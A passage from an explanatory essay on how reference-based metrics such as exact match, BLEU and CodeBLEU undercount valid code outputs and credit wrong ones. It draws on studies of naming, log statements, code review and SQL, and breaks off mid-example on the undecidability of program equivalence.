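A score can also be below q when the evaluator credits the wrong outputs. Suppose an evaluator accepts anything with a token edit similarity of at least 0.9. Of the three candidates for summing positive numbers, it accepts only the line with the reversed sign (0.92). It rejects the renamed line (0.77) and the loop (0.39), which both work. S is one third and q is two thirds, so S is still a lower bound on q, even though c is 0 and f is 1.

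Exact match keeps f near zero as long as the references are good. This is reasonable to assume for code that has passed tests and review, but less so for review comments. For *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026), two reviewers read a sample of code changes and their comments from a widely used dataset with 117,739 training pairs. In that sample, they found 184 pairs that did not fit the goal of generating actionable comments from the change alone. If the test data contain similar pairs, a model that reproduces one of those comments word for word gets full credit for a poor output.

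### A graded score is not a success rate

S in the equation above does not describe BLEU and the other graded scores, because they don't accept or reject outputs. Their average has a similar form, q times the average score of the valid outputs plus 1 − q times the average score of the invalid ones. But invalid outputs often score well. A model that wrote the reversed line on every task would average a BLEU of 0.79 with no valid outputs, while one that always wrote the loop would average 0.28 with every output valid. An average BLEU of 0.32 is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share of valid outputs.

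The same thing happens to human translators' scores. *BLEU*, the 2002 paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues that introduced the score, tested it on about 500 sentences from 40 news stories. A human translator scored 0.2571 against two reference translations and 0.3468 against four. The score rose by about a third because references were added, not because the translation improved. Nor does 0.2571 mean that only a quarter of the sentences were right. It was the best of five results, well above the 0.0930 of the best machine translation system.

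### What makes the credit rate small

Most programming tasks leave many choices open, and exact match requires the model to make every one of them as the developer did. Suppose a valid output agrees with the reference on each choice with probability p, and the choices are independent. With k choices, c is then p to the power k. If p is 0.9, c is 0.35 for ten choices and 0.12 for twenty. Choices in real code are not independent, since choosing a loop also settles several other choices, but each additional open choice still gives a valid output another way to differ from the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, makes this its most basic objection to matching, saying that too many different programs are functionally equivalent to any one reference.

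Names are the best-studied of these choices. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) gave students and professional developers short scenarios, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and asked them to name the variables and functions. The median probability that two people would choose the same name was 6.9%. Exact matches would be even rarer, because the researchers merged names that differed only in capitalisation, word separators or small spelling errors. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) reported a median of 4.9%, and *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) reported 6.0%. In Feitelson's study, most developers could usually understand a name that someone else had chosen, so the disagreement was mostly between acceptable names.

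These experiments also show that the best attainable exact-match score can be far below 100%. When 40 participants in the non-verbal study named a variable for the floor requested in an elevator, they gave 27 different names, and only 9 participants chose the most popular one. Even with access to this whole distribution, a model could do no better than always choosing that name, which would match a randomly chosen participant 22.5% of the time. In the 2024 reproduction, the share of the most popular name ranged from 6% to 45% across variables.

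Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, describe a similar limit in biomedical imaging, where experts disagree about where to draw the outline of a tumour or a cell. They call it peak ground truth, the point beyond which more similarity to the reference no longer means better real-world performance. They propose estimating it from how well annotators agree with each other, as a lower bound, and how well each annotator agrees with their own earlier work, as an upper bound. An evaluator with only one developer's answer per task can't compute either bound.

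A model that completes code in an existing file has more information than the participants in a naming survey, because it can see the names that the project already uses. The wording of the task also affects which names are chosen. Feitelson and colleagues gave some participants an English description of a credit card scheme that used the word "benefit", and almost all of them used that word in their names. Participants who read the description in Hebrew also chose "treat", "gift" and "bonus". A benchmark whose task descriptions contain the developer's vocabulary will therefore have a higher c than one that describes the same tasks in other words.

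A longer output has more places to differ from the reference. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) compares completions that failed exact match with the reference, character by character. More than 91% of characters matched in the first 5% of the reference, but only 7 to 9% matched in the last 5%. This drop exaggerates how different the code was, because one extra character early on shifts everything after it out of position. Some of the completions were also wrong. But exact match gives a completion that diverges in its last few characters the same score as one that diverges at the start.

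### Log statements in five languages

Log statements combine several of these difficulties, because a benchmark can compare the statement's position in the code, its severity level (such as debug or error) and its message. In *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios*, Kusama, Shu and colleagues (2026) took methods from public GitHub repositories, removed one log statement at a time and asked models to put it back. The test set has 15,000 cases, split evenly among Java, Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and C#. The best system was UniLog, which finds the five most similar training examples and adds them to the prompt. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so the results are better evidence about the scoring than about what current models can do.

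UniLog matched the developer's position in 75.23% of cases and the developer's level in 71.26%, but it matched the exact message in only 22.74%. All three matched in 20.35% of cases. If the three were independent, they would all have matched in about 12%, so the matches tend to occur in the same cases, presumably the more formulaic ones. A score that requires every element to match can't be higher than the lowest individual match rate, which here is the rate for the exact wording of the message.

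Functions with several log statements are even harder to match. Kusama and colleagues also gave an older open model, Llama 3, 1,000 functions containing 1,853 log statements in total, and asked it to restore them all without telling it how many there were. It found about half of the developers' positions, but reproduced every position, level and message in only one function. Much of this was due to the model, since fewer than a quarter of the positions it proposed were the developers'. But a careful engineer who wrote each message in their own words would also reproduce almost no functions exactly.

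To see how many of UniLog's messages were good despite failing exact match, Kusama and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge. For each of the 15,000 messages, the judge saw the developer's message and the surrounding code, and picked one of three classes:

| Class | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same information as the reference | 5,987 | 39.9% |
| Meaningful but not equivalent | 8,962 | 59.8% |
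| Meaningless | 51 | 0.3% |

The roughly 3,411 exact matches must be part of the first class, even though Kusama and colleagues describe its messages as equivalent "despite surface-level differences". The three classes already add up to 15,000, so the exact matches can't be a separate group, and a message identical to the reference is equivalent to it. The other 2,576 or so messages in the class, 17.2% of the total, gave the same information in different words. If equivalence to the reference were the right standard of validity, exact match would have a credit rate of 0.57.

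The judge, GPT-5.2, was fairly reliable. Two of the researchers independently classified 375 sampled messages with near-perfect agreement and settled their differences by discussion. GPT-5.2's labels matched theirs on 92.5% of the sample and differed on about 28 messages. Identical messages are easy to classify, so most of the errors were probably among the 290 or so messages that differed from the reference. The error rate for that group would be closer to 10%. The researchers prompted the judge to be conservative about declaring two messages equivalent, so the 39.9% figure may be somewhat low.

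Older manual checks give a wide range for the share of rejected messages that are equivalent to the reference. In Kusama and colleagues' data, the share is 22%, or 2,576 of the 11,589 messages that failed exact match. *Using Deep Learning to Generate Complete Log Statements* (2022) reports 28% for 300 "wrong" predictions from an earlier system. *Log Statements Generation via Deep Learning* (2023) reports 66% for 300 partially correct predictions from that system's successor. The systems and samples differ, and the annotators may also have used different standards for deciding when two log messages contain the same information, which is hard to define exactly.

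The 59.8% is harder to interpret because some of these messages are wrong. In one example, the developer's message reports an unimplemented function and gives its identifier, a string of hexadecimal digits. UniLog's message names the right function but gives the wrong identifier, which could mislead anyone searching the logs for it. BLEU would still score this message highly because almost all the words match.

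Other messages in this class may be valid alternatives. Suppose a developer logs that a program is about to retry a connection, and the model logs which server refused it. Either message could help someone diagnose the fault, but they contain different information, so the judge would have to call them not equivalent. The prompt's stated goal is to decide whether the new message is a good alternative to the reference, but its class definitions depend on equivalence, and a message can be a good alternative without being equivalent. Comparing meanings instead of strings raises c, but a valid message about something else still fails when it is compared with only one reference.

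If the judge's classes are right, the share of valid messages could be from 39.9%, if none of the second class is valid, to 99.7%, if all of it is. The credit rate of exact match would then fall from 0.57 to 0.23 across that range. To narrow the range, someone would have to judge each message on its merits rather than against the developer's. The range covers only messages, because the judge was told to ignore position and level. Some of UniLog's positions that differ from the developer's may also be valid. Kusama and colleagues suggest that loops and the ends of methods offer several reasonable places for a log statement. DeepSeek-V3, the best general-purpose model they tested, matched the developer's position in 26.3% of cases inside loops, compared with 56.4% in error-handling code.

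### Why Python scored lower than JavaScript

UniLog's messages matched exactly in 46.83% of the JavaScript cases but only 11.33% of the Python ones. Kusama and colleagues link the gap to how varied developers' messages are in each language. They measure variety with distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in the reference messages that are unique. JavaScript messages were particularly repetitive in error-handling and branching code, and DeepSeek-V3's BLEU scores were highest there. Python messages were more varied in most parts of the code, and its BLEU scores were consistently low. The researchers call the relationship between variety and BLEU a negative correlation, but they show it as two heatmaps and don't give a coefficient.

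Severity levels show a similar difference. In error-handling code, JavaScript developers chose the level "error" 78.8% of the time, and Python developers 44.7%. A model that always answered "error" would therefore score much higher in JavaScript. In Python, it would have beaten DeepSeek-V3, which matched the developer's level in 40.2% of those cases.

Varied references probably lower c, because a model has less chance of guessing which of several good messages the developer wrote. But the gap between the languages may have other causes. Python messages could be harder to write well, which would lower q. We can't check this with the judge's classes, because Kusama and colleagues report them only for all five languages together. Their benchmark may also favour JavaScript. They sampled 30,000 log statements per language, which was 87% of those available in JavaScript but only 7% in Python. When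 they split the data into training and test sets, they kept statements from the same file together, but not statements from the same project. A JavaScript test case is therefore more likely than a Python one to have similar statements from the same project in the training data, where UniLog can find and imitate them.

### Comments from automated code review

Valid review comments can vary even more than log messages, because a reviewer chooses which problem to raise as well as how to word it. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) surveyed 24 studies published between May 2015 and April 2024. When systems generated one comment per case, between 0.003% and 3% of the comments matched the developer's exactly, and BLEU scores ranged from 1 to 12%. In studies where people judged the comments, they accepted 48 to 56% of them.

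A BLEU of 12% measures overlap in wording, while 48% is a share of cases that people accepted, so the gap of around 40 percentage points between the two ranges is not the share of good comments that BLEU misses. If every comment were good but worded differently from the developer's, acceptance would be 100% and BLEU could still be 10%.

The two ranges also seem to come from different systems. The 48% and 56% appear to be the results of RSharer and RSharer+, which retrieve old comments on similar code instead of writing new ones. Annotators looked at three retrieved comments for each of 200 pieces of code, and found at least one reasonable comment for 97 pieces with RSharer and 113 with RSharer+. Because the percentages count pieces of code rather than comments, RSharer's 97 successes could mean 97 to 291 reasonable comments out of 600, or 16% to 49%.

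Heumüller and Ortmeier also quote Google's guidance for machine translation, which describes BLEU scores below 10% as "almost useless", but they add that it may not apply to code review. The guidance fits code review poorly because a good comment about a different bug from the one in the reference can score as low as a bad translation.

One paper in the survey, AUGER (2022), does allow a comparison within a single system. It manually checked 100 of its comment generator's outputs that did not match the developer's comment and found 51% of them useful. Even if the generator had reached 3% exact matches, the top of the survey's range, and all of those had been useful, exact match would have credited less than 6% of its useful comments. Only 62% of the human-written comments were useful by the same standard, so matching the developer doesn't guarantee a good comment, just as it didn't guarantee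 acceptance by METR's maintainers.

Newer review tools also produce many comments that are worth reading. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), annotators examined 150 comments by 11 automated reviewers without seeing the benchmark judge's scores. They found that 91 (60.7%) identified real issues.

Some recent benchmarks avoid treating every unmatched comment as a mistake. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports how many known problems a reviewer finds, but not what share of its comments are right, because an unmatched comment may still raise a valid concern. This avoids penalising valid alternatives, but it also doesn't penalise a reviewer that raises many false alarms. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) instead sorts unmatched comments into two classes. A comment is "plausible" if it is factually correct and raises a reasonable concern that no human reviewer mentioned, and "fabricated" if, for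 example, it describes a bug that doesn't exist. The log-statement study put the message with the wrong identifier in the same class as any valid alternatives.

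## How well reference scores track correctness and human judgement

Scores that are all too low can still be useful if good outputs reliably score higher than bad ones. Researchers usually check this with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the rankings. Published correlations for reference scores run from slightly below 0 to almost 1. The studies compare the scores with test results or people's ratings, using single outputs or system averages.

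### Correct and incorrect programs

Researchers test whether a score tracks functional correctness by running each program and checking whether the ones that work score higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) did this for BLEU using HumanEval, its new set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem with the largest Codex model and plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions separately. The scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The plots cover four randomly chosen problems and include no correlation, so they don't show how weak the relationship is overall. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) found the same overlap on two problems in Verilog, a hardware design language.

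Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, had ten models attempt HumanEval and 257 short problems from MBPP, another Python benchmark. Across all outputs, CodeBERTScore had a correlation of only 0.16 with passing the tests, slightly lower than the 0.19 for plain character-level edit similarity. At that level, passing outputs are on average only about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the reference than failing ones.

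Variable names do not seem to be the main reason. When Naik replaced them with generic names in the output, the reference or both, the average CodeBERTScore changed by less than 0.04. The ranking of outputs also stayed much the same, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.8 with the original.

Ghoummaid and colleagues report somewhat higher figures for HumanEval translated into four languages, using solutions from a single Codex model. BLEU's Pearson correlation with functional correctness ranged from 0.13 in C++ to 0.29 in Java, and CodeBERTScore's ranged from 0.33 to 0.41. MATCH, which is trained on test results and needs no reference, reached 0.59 to 0.70.

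*Translated machine code.* Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested similarity scores on decompilation, the translation of machine-level code back into a higher-level language. They compiled 1,024 randomly generated C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its intermediate values when it runs, and had a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta translate the resulting assembly code. They then compiled and ran each translation, and counted it as correct if its checksum matched the original's.

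The similarity scores compared the recompiled assembly with the original assembly. No developer's answer is involved, so the study is about text similarity in general, not developers' choices. The comparison excludes translations that failed to compile, since they produced no assembly.

| Original program compiled | Score | Mean if correct | Mean if incorrect | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
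| Without optimisation | BLEU, single tokens | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| | BLEU, up to four tokens | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| With heavy optimisation | BLEU, single tokens | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| | BLEU, up to four tokens | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Without optimisation, incorrect translations scored as high as correct ones or slightly higher. Näumann and colleagues conclude that BLEU is unrelated to correctness. This slightly overstates the case for the optimised programs, where two of the three correlations are statistically significant. But even with the highest correlation, 0.35, CodeBLEU accounts for only about 12% of the variation in correctness.

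*Concurrent programs.* In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to write Java programs in which several threads run at once. The 115 problems were 43 based on a textbook and 72 variants of those. A bug in such a program may cause a failure only when the threads interleave in a particular order, which an ordinary test may never trigger. They therefore used a model checker, software that systematically works through the possible orders up to a set limit. Of the 2,645 programs, 829 passed, meaning that they compiled and the checker reported no error.

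They also compared each program with a reference solution, using only the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Programs that passed | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.58 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7% | 0.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues cite Mistral and Mixtral as models with moderate CodeBLEU scores despite very low pass rates. Zephyr is a better example than Mixtral, which ranks 14th of 23 by pass rate. Zephyr solved 4 problems and WizardCoder solved 48, yet Zephyr's CodeBLEU score is clearly higher. Most of the errors recorded for Zephyr and Mistral were compilation errors. In a sample from all the models, compilation errors were mainly syntax errors and missing imports. A missing import stops a program from compiling but barely changes its syntax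 tree or data flow.

Correct programs had a somewhat higher median CodeBLEU (0.536) than incorrect ones, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. The checker tests for problems such as deadlocks and unsafe access to shared data, not for wrong results, so it can pass incorrect programs. Two of the researchers inspected 115 programs that had passed and found that 9 were wrong, which is far too few to explain the overlap.

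### Review comments

Review comments can't be run, so people have to grade them. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,291 comments by human reviewers with those that four automated systems wrote about the same code. Three of the researchers graded all 5,164 generated comments from 1 (unrelated to the human comment) to 5 (identical to it). The Spearman correlation with these grades was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.25 for ROUGE and 0.21 for METEOR, another overlap metric.

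The graders did not look at the code. They assumed that the developer's comment was right and graded how well the generated one agreed with it in meaning, so the grades do not measure usefulness. A comment that identified a different, real bug would get a 1. BLEU should have correlated better with these grades than with grades of usefulness, because the graders and the metric used the same reference.

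The grades were also very uneven, with 90.8% of the comments getting a 1, which limits how high the correlations could go. Spearman's correlation treats those thousands of comments as tied, so a score that ranks them in a definite order can't match the grades perfectly. With these grades, the highest possible correlation for a score without ties is about 0.50. BLEU's 0.22 is still poor, but less so when compared with that limit. The best embedding model that Jiang and colleagues tried, which compares comments as vectors, got 0.38, fairly close to the limit. ChatGPT, asked to grade the comments on the same scale, reached 0.47, but that isn't directly comparable because it also gave tied grades and could in principle have reached 1.

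BLEU rose with the grade on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, its median was 1.9 for comments graded 1 and 8.6 for comments graded 4, a grade given to comments that meant the same as the human comment in different words. But some comments graded 1 scored as high as 70.7. An average BLEU of 8 could therefore come from a system that usually makes the reviewer's point, or from one that mostly writes irrelevant comments but occasionally matches the reviewer's wording by chance.

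### Editing effort

The best argument for keeping overlap metrics comes from the programmers' ratings that Dibia and colleagues collected. Edit similarity correlated less strongly with how valuable programmers found the code than passing the tests did (0.48 versus 0.62), but it adds information about code that fails its tests.

Dibia and colleagues split the outputs at the median edit similarity. Failing code with low similarity usually got low ratings. Failing code with high similarity got ratings spread across the whole scale, so a low similarity was more informative than a high one. They then combined the two measures:

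$$\text{Combined} = \min(1,\ \text{Pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

Pass is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Correct code therefore scores 1 however it is written, and incorrect code gets its edit similarity as partial credit. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with value. In the example of summing the positive numbers in a list, the loop scores 1 and the line with the reversed sign scores 0.96. The 0.96 is reasonable as a measure of the work left for a programmer who knows the line is wrong, since the repair takes one keystroke, but it would be absurd as a measure of correctness.

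Edit similarity correlated less strongly with programmers' ratings of the effort needed to fix the code (0.48) than passing the tests did (0.62). The question asked how much work it would take to turn the output into a correct solution similar to the human one, which should have favoured edit similarity. Edit similarity probably did worse because a valid alternative needs no repair but can be many edits away from the reference. The combined score reduces this problem by using similarity only when the tests fail, but failing code may still be closer to a correct program that the developer did not write.

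These correlations also depend on the sample, which over-represented problems where tests and similarity disagreed. Based on the largest model's outputs, such problems made up two thirds of the sample, compared with about 30% of HumanEval. In an ordinary sample, similarity alone would probably correlate better with value, but would add less information beyond the test result.

Dibia and colleagues expect valid but very different solutions to be fairly rare, because developers prefer conventional code and models learn the same conventions. This is plausible for the structure of short functions but less so for names, since developers in the naming experiments seldom chose the same one.

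Naik found a Kendall correlation of 0.72 between CodeBERTScore and what the paper calls editing effort, but measured that effort by calculating edit similarity, without asking any programmers. The 0.72 therefore shows that two ways of comparing an output with the same reference largely agree. The evidence that either reflects real work is still the 0.48 from Dibia and colleagues.

### Why some correlations are close to 1

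Ren and colleagues validated CodeBLEU by comparing it with human ratings, and their correlations were far higher than any of these. For each of three tasks, ten people rated the outputs of three or four systems on 50 inputs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ren and colleagues averaged the ratings for each system and correlated the averages with its scores:

| Task | Systems | BLEU, out of 100 | Human rating | CodeBLEU's correlation | BLEU's correlation | Exact match's correlation |
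|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Java from a description | 4 | 12.0 to 26.5 | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.912 |
| Translating Java to C# | 4 | 44.5 to 81.1 | 3.3 to 4.3 | 0.970 | 0.940 | 0.968 |
| Fixing bugs in Java | 3 | 90.4 to 92.8 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 0.979 | 0.923 | 0.999 |

Each correlation here is computed from three or four points, one per system. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, recommends at least five. With three systems, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.979 about 13% of the time, assuming normally distributed values. So the table is weak evidence that CodeBLEU tracks ratings better than BLEU does, since their correlations differ by at most 0.056.

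Ren and colleagues also split their test sets into 20 blocks and found statistically significant differences in CodeBLEU between systems. This shows that the scores are repeatable, but it doesn't show that they are valid.

*Averages and single outputs.* A score's average for each system can correlate strongly with correctness even when the score is a poor guide to whether any one output is correct. Suppose correct programs average 0.50 on some score and incorrect ones 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.20 within each group. Ten systems have pass rates of 0%, 10% and so on up to 90%, and each attempts 1,000 tasks. For single programs, the correlation between score and correctness is only about 0.12, because the 0.05 difference is small compared with the spread. But averaging over 1,000 tasks removes most of the spread. A system's average is then close to 0.45 plus 0.05 times its pass rate,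 and the correlation between average score and pass rate is about 0.9.

In real data, too, reference scores track correctness and human judgement better for whole systems than for single outputs. Across Naik's ten models, average edit similarity correlates with the pass rate at about 0.85 on HumanEval and 0.81 on MBPP, compared with 0.19 for single outputs. Wei reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for sentences. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) also found much lower correlations for single segments than for systems.

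The calculation assumes that correct programs score the same on average whichever system wrote them. If they don't, averaging does not help. On HumanEval, StarChat2 passed 36.6% of the problems and had an average edit similarity of 0.19, while CodeLLaMA passed only 1.8% but had an average of 0.22.

A score can more easily rank systems that differ greatly in quality. Ren and colleagues' systems for translating Java to C# ranged from an older statistical method to human experts, whom they scored as a fourth system. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that a few systems with very high or low scores can arbitrarily inflate a Pearson correlation. In *CONCUR*, CodeBLEU's correlation with the pass rate is about 0.72 across all 23 models, but about 0.45 without the four best.

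Most papers compare a new system with close competitors, and in such comparisons reference scores can lose their correlation with human judgement. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of summarisation systems with small differences in automatic score, as is often the case in practice, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement in realistic comparisons was near 0. In *Out of the BLEU* (2022), BLEU, RUBY and CodeBLEU each disagreed with human graders about at least one pair of models on short Python snippets, though chrF and ROUGE-L did not.

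*How much freedom the task leaves.* Exact match had its highest correlation, 0.999, on bug fixing and its lowest, 0.912, on writing Java from a description. With so few systems, the difference could be chance, but Ren and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A small bug usually has one fix, so the raters were effectively looking for that fix too. Translation is also fairly constrained. The human experts' C# matched the reference exactly in 63.5% of cases, which would be very unusual for log messages or review comments.

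The task also affects what a given score means. The worst bug-fixing system had a BLEU of 90.4 but a human rating of 1.4. Buggy code and its corrected version are nearly identical, so a model that leaves the bug in place still scores very well. The best system at writing Java from a description had a BLEU of 26.5 and a rating of 3.1. Pooling all 11 results lowers BLEU's correlation with the human ratings to about 0.03 and CodeBLEU's to 0.16. The correlations above 0.9 therefore apply only within each task.

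### Errors in both directions

Low correlations are harder to accept because the scores overvalue bad outputs as well as undervaluing good ones. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, one reviewer wrote "We don't need super here", and a system wrote "Unnecessary call to super". The graders gave the system's comment a 4, but its BLEU was 17.5. Another reviewer wrote "swallow?", meaning that the code was silently ignoring an error, and another system wrote "stringbuilder?". That comment got the lowest grade but a BLEU of 70.7, because the question mark it shares with the reviewer's comment is one of only two tokens.

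Such accidents happen easily in short texts, but longer programs also get credit they don't deserve. *PCEval* (2026) tests models on code for Arduino circuit boards by running it in a simulator. In one of its tasks, GPT-4.1's working programs averaged a CodeBLEU of 0.53 and its failing ones 0.52. *PCEval* suggests that this is due to subtle mistakes such as a wrong pin number, which makes the program address the wrong part of the circuit while almost all of its text still matches. Näumann and colleagues give an example from machine code, where one instruction calculates a memory address without reading what is stored there. If a decompiler treats it as a read, the program behaves differently but its text is almost the same.

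This second kind of error is a bigger problem for code than for the translations BLEU was built to score. When Wei sorted Chinese-to-English translations by human rating, BLEU hardly separated the bad from the average, but the translations with the highest BLEU scores were almost always good. A sentence that nearly copies a professional translation is usually a good translation, but a small difference from a correct program may stop code from compiling.

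## Additional references, equivalence checks and calibrated judges

An evaluator who can't run tests can still raise the credit rate c, the share of valid outputs that a scoring rule accepts. More references give a valid output more chances to match. Normalisation and equivalence checks ignore differences that don't affect the answer, and a judge can accept outputs that no formula would match. Any of these can also raise the false credit rate f, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the scoring has improved.

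### More references

Suppose an evaluator who uses BLEU adds the loop as a second reference for the task of summing the positive numbers in a list. These three outputs match neither reference exactly:

| Candidate | BLEU with the developer's line only | BLEU with the loop added |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with `total` renamed to `s` (valid) | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Loop with the sign reversed (invalid) | 0.18 | 0.84 |
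| Developer's line with `x` renamed to `n` (valid) | 0 | 0 |

With one reference, BLEU happened to rank the valid loop above the invalid one. The second reference reverses that order. It raises the score of anything that looks like the loop, and BLEU still penalises a changed name more than a reversed sign. The renamed line's score doesn't rise, because the loop doesn't contain `n` either.

BLEU also pools the references. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", and a bad translation reads "I always invariably perpetually do". Every word occurs in some reference, so the translation's single-word precision is perfect and only the longer n-grams lower its score. Code that takes its variable names from one reference and its return statement from another can get credit in the same way, although it may not run.

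Exact match avoids this if the output has to equal one whole reference. Each extra reference then raises c, but by less and less. Suppose developers would write the most common valid answer 40% of the time and the next most common 20%, with ten rarer answers sharing the rest equally. If the model's valid outputs follow the same distribution and each reference comes from a randomly chosen developer, c is 0.22 with one reference, 0.36 with two, 0.53 with four, 0.67 with eight and 0.79 with sixteen. The second reference adds more than the last eight combined, because later developers mostly repeat answers that are already among the references.

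In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to collect almost every valid translation of a sentence. Their annotators listed interchangeable versions of each phrase and combined them into networks, for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. With all the annotators' work merged, the median Arabic sentence had about 200 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence about 850 billion. Each annotator needed two to two and a half hours per sentence.

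A third annotator's network changed the edit distance between a translation and its closest match by no more than 1%, so Dreyer and Marcu concluded that two or three annotators were enough. Yet independent professional translations were still, on average, 19% away from the closest match for Arabic and 34% away for Chinese. About half of the edits involved trivial differences, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that", so the networks still lacked many valid translations. Annotators who follow the same procedure probably leave out the same translations, which makes their agreement better evidence of reliability than of coverage.

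The extra references helped separate good translations from bad ones. For Arabic, the average error score of machine translations was 1.15 times that of human translations when BLEU had one reference, and 1.38 times when it had three. With the networks, the ratio was about 1.9, although part of that gain may come from using edit distance instead of BLEU.

Which references an evaluator adds can matter more than how many. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied 22 systems from a 2019 competition in English-to-German translation. Human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the source, so BLEU favours systems that do the same. The researchers therefore paid linguists to paraphrase the existing references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They measured how well each set of references ranked the systems,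 using Kendall's correlation with human ratings:

| References | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 |
| A second ordinary translation | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Original and second translation together | 0.75 |
| Both translations and a paraphrase of each | 0.75 |

A single paraphrase did better than all four references together. Freitag and colleagues explain that the n-grams a system's output shares with a paraphrase are mostly ones it already shares with an ordinary translation, so adding paraphrases hardly changes the score. Human raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so the most accurate reference isn't necessarily the best one to score against. The differences in correlation are small. Rising from 0.72 to 0.79 puts about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right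 order.

The same probably applies to code. A second answer from the developer's own team will share the team's idioms, so it would add less than one from someone who solved the task another way.

Scores based on different numbers of references aren't comparable, as the human translator's BLEU scores with two and four references showed. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) built evaluation datasets from three programming benchmarks. One dataset has an average of 13 reference programs per task, and the other two have only one per task. If an evaluator takes the best match for each output, a model will tend to score higher on the dataset with 13 simply because it has more references. The same problem arises within a benchmark if some tasks have more references than others. Randomly drawing the same number of references for every task removes the problem but leaves some available references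 unused.

### Normalising code before comparing it

Some valid alternatives differ from the reference only in ways that an evaluator can remove mechanically. For example, it can parse both programs and print them in one fixed layout, which eliminates differences in spacing, line breaks and optional brackets. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) found that one of 180 recorded conflicts was only a difference in line endings and disappeared once both sides used the same kind.

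Local variable names are the next step. If the evaluator replaces each one with `v1`, `v2` and so on in order of appearance, the developer's line and the renamed line both become:

```python
return sum(v1 for v1 in xs if v1 > 0)
```

The two now match exactly, and the line with the reversed sign still doesn't. Here normalisation raises c without raising f.

Renaming matters when other code uses the name. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the reference is a function called `bubbleSort`, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. One candidate copies it but doesn't compile, because it has `=` where the comparison `>` should be. Its BLEU score is 0.961. Another candidate sorts correctly but uses different names, and it scores 0.204. It calls the function `sortBubble`, so any program that calls `bubbleSort` would fail. An evaluator should ignore that change only if the task left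 the function's name open. Even with the names normalised, the second candidate wouldn't match the reference exactly, because it has an extra check that stops early when the list is already sorted.

More ambitious rules need more conditions. Treating `a + b` and `b + a` as the same is safe for whole numbers but not for strings, where order changes the result. A rule that ignores such a condition will accept some wrong programs. Even BLEU's normalisation could make this mistake with code. Papineni and colleagues ignored only capitalisation, which is sensible for news stories, but `Total` and `total` are different variables in Python.

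### Comparing the results of database queries

In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question such as "Which employees earn more than 50,000?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Two correct queries can look very different because SQL has many ways to combine and filter tables. Evaluators therefore often run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compare the results.

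This gives credit to most valid alternatives, but the result depends on what the database contains. These two conditions select the same employees unless somebody earns exactly 50,000:

```sql
WHERE salary > 50000
WHERE salary >= 50000
```

If nobody does, the evaluator accepts the wrong query. The risk is greatest when the correct answer is an empty table, since many unrelated queries also return nothing. Adding databases with rows at such boundaries lowers f. The evaluator also has to decide when row order, column order and repeated rows matter, and a bad decision can make it accept wrong queries or reject correct ones.

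Comparing the results of queries instead of their text still depends on one person's reading of the question. "Who are our best customers?" could mean the customers who place the most orders or the ones who spend the most money. If the reference uses one meaning, a well-written query for the other will fail.

### Why no program can always decide equivalence

It would be convenient to have a program that takes any two pieces of code and always determines whether they behave identically. No such program can exist. To see why, take any program `m` and any input `w`, and write two functions:

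```python
def first(x):
    run(m, w)
    return 0

def second(x):
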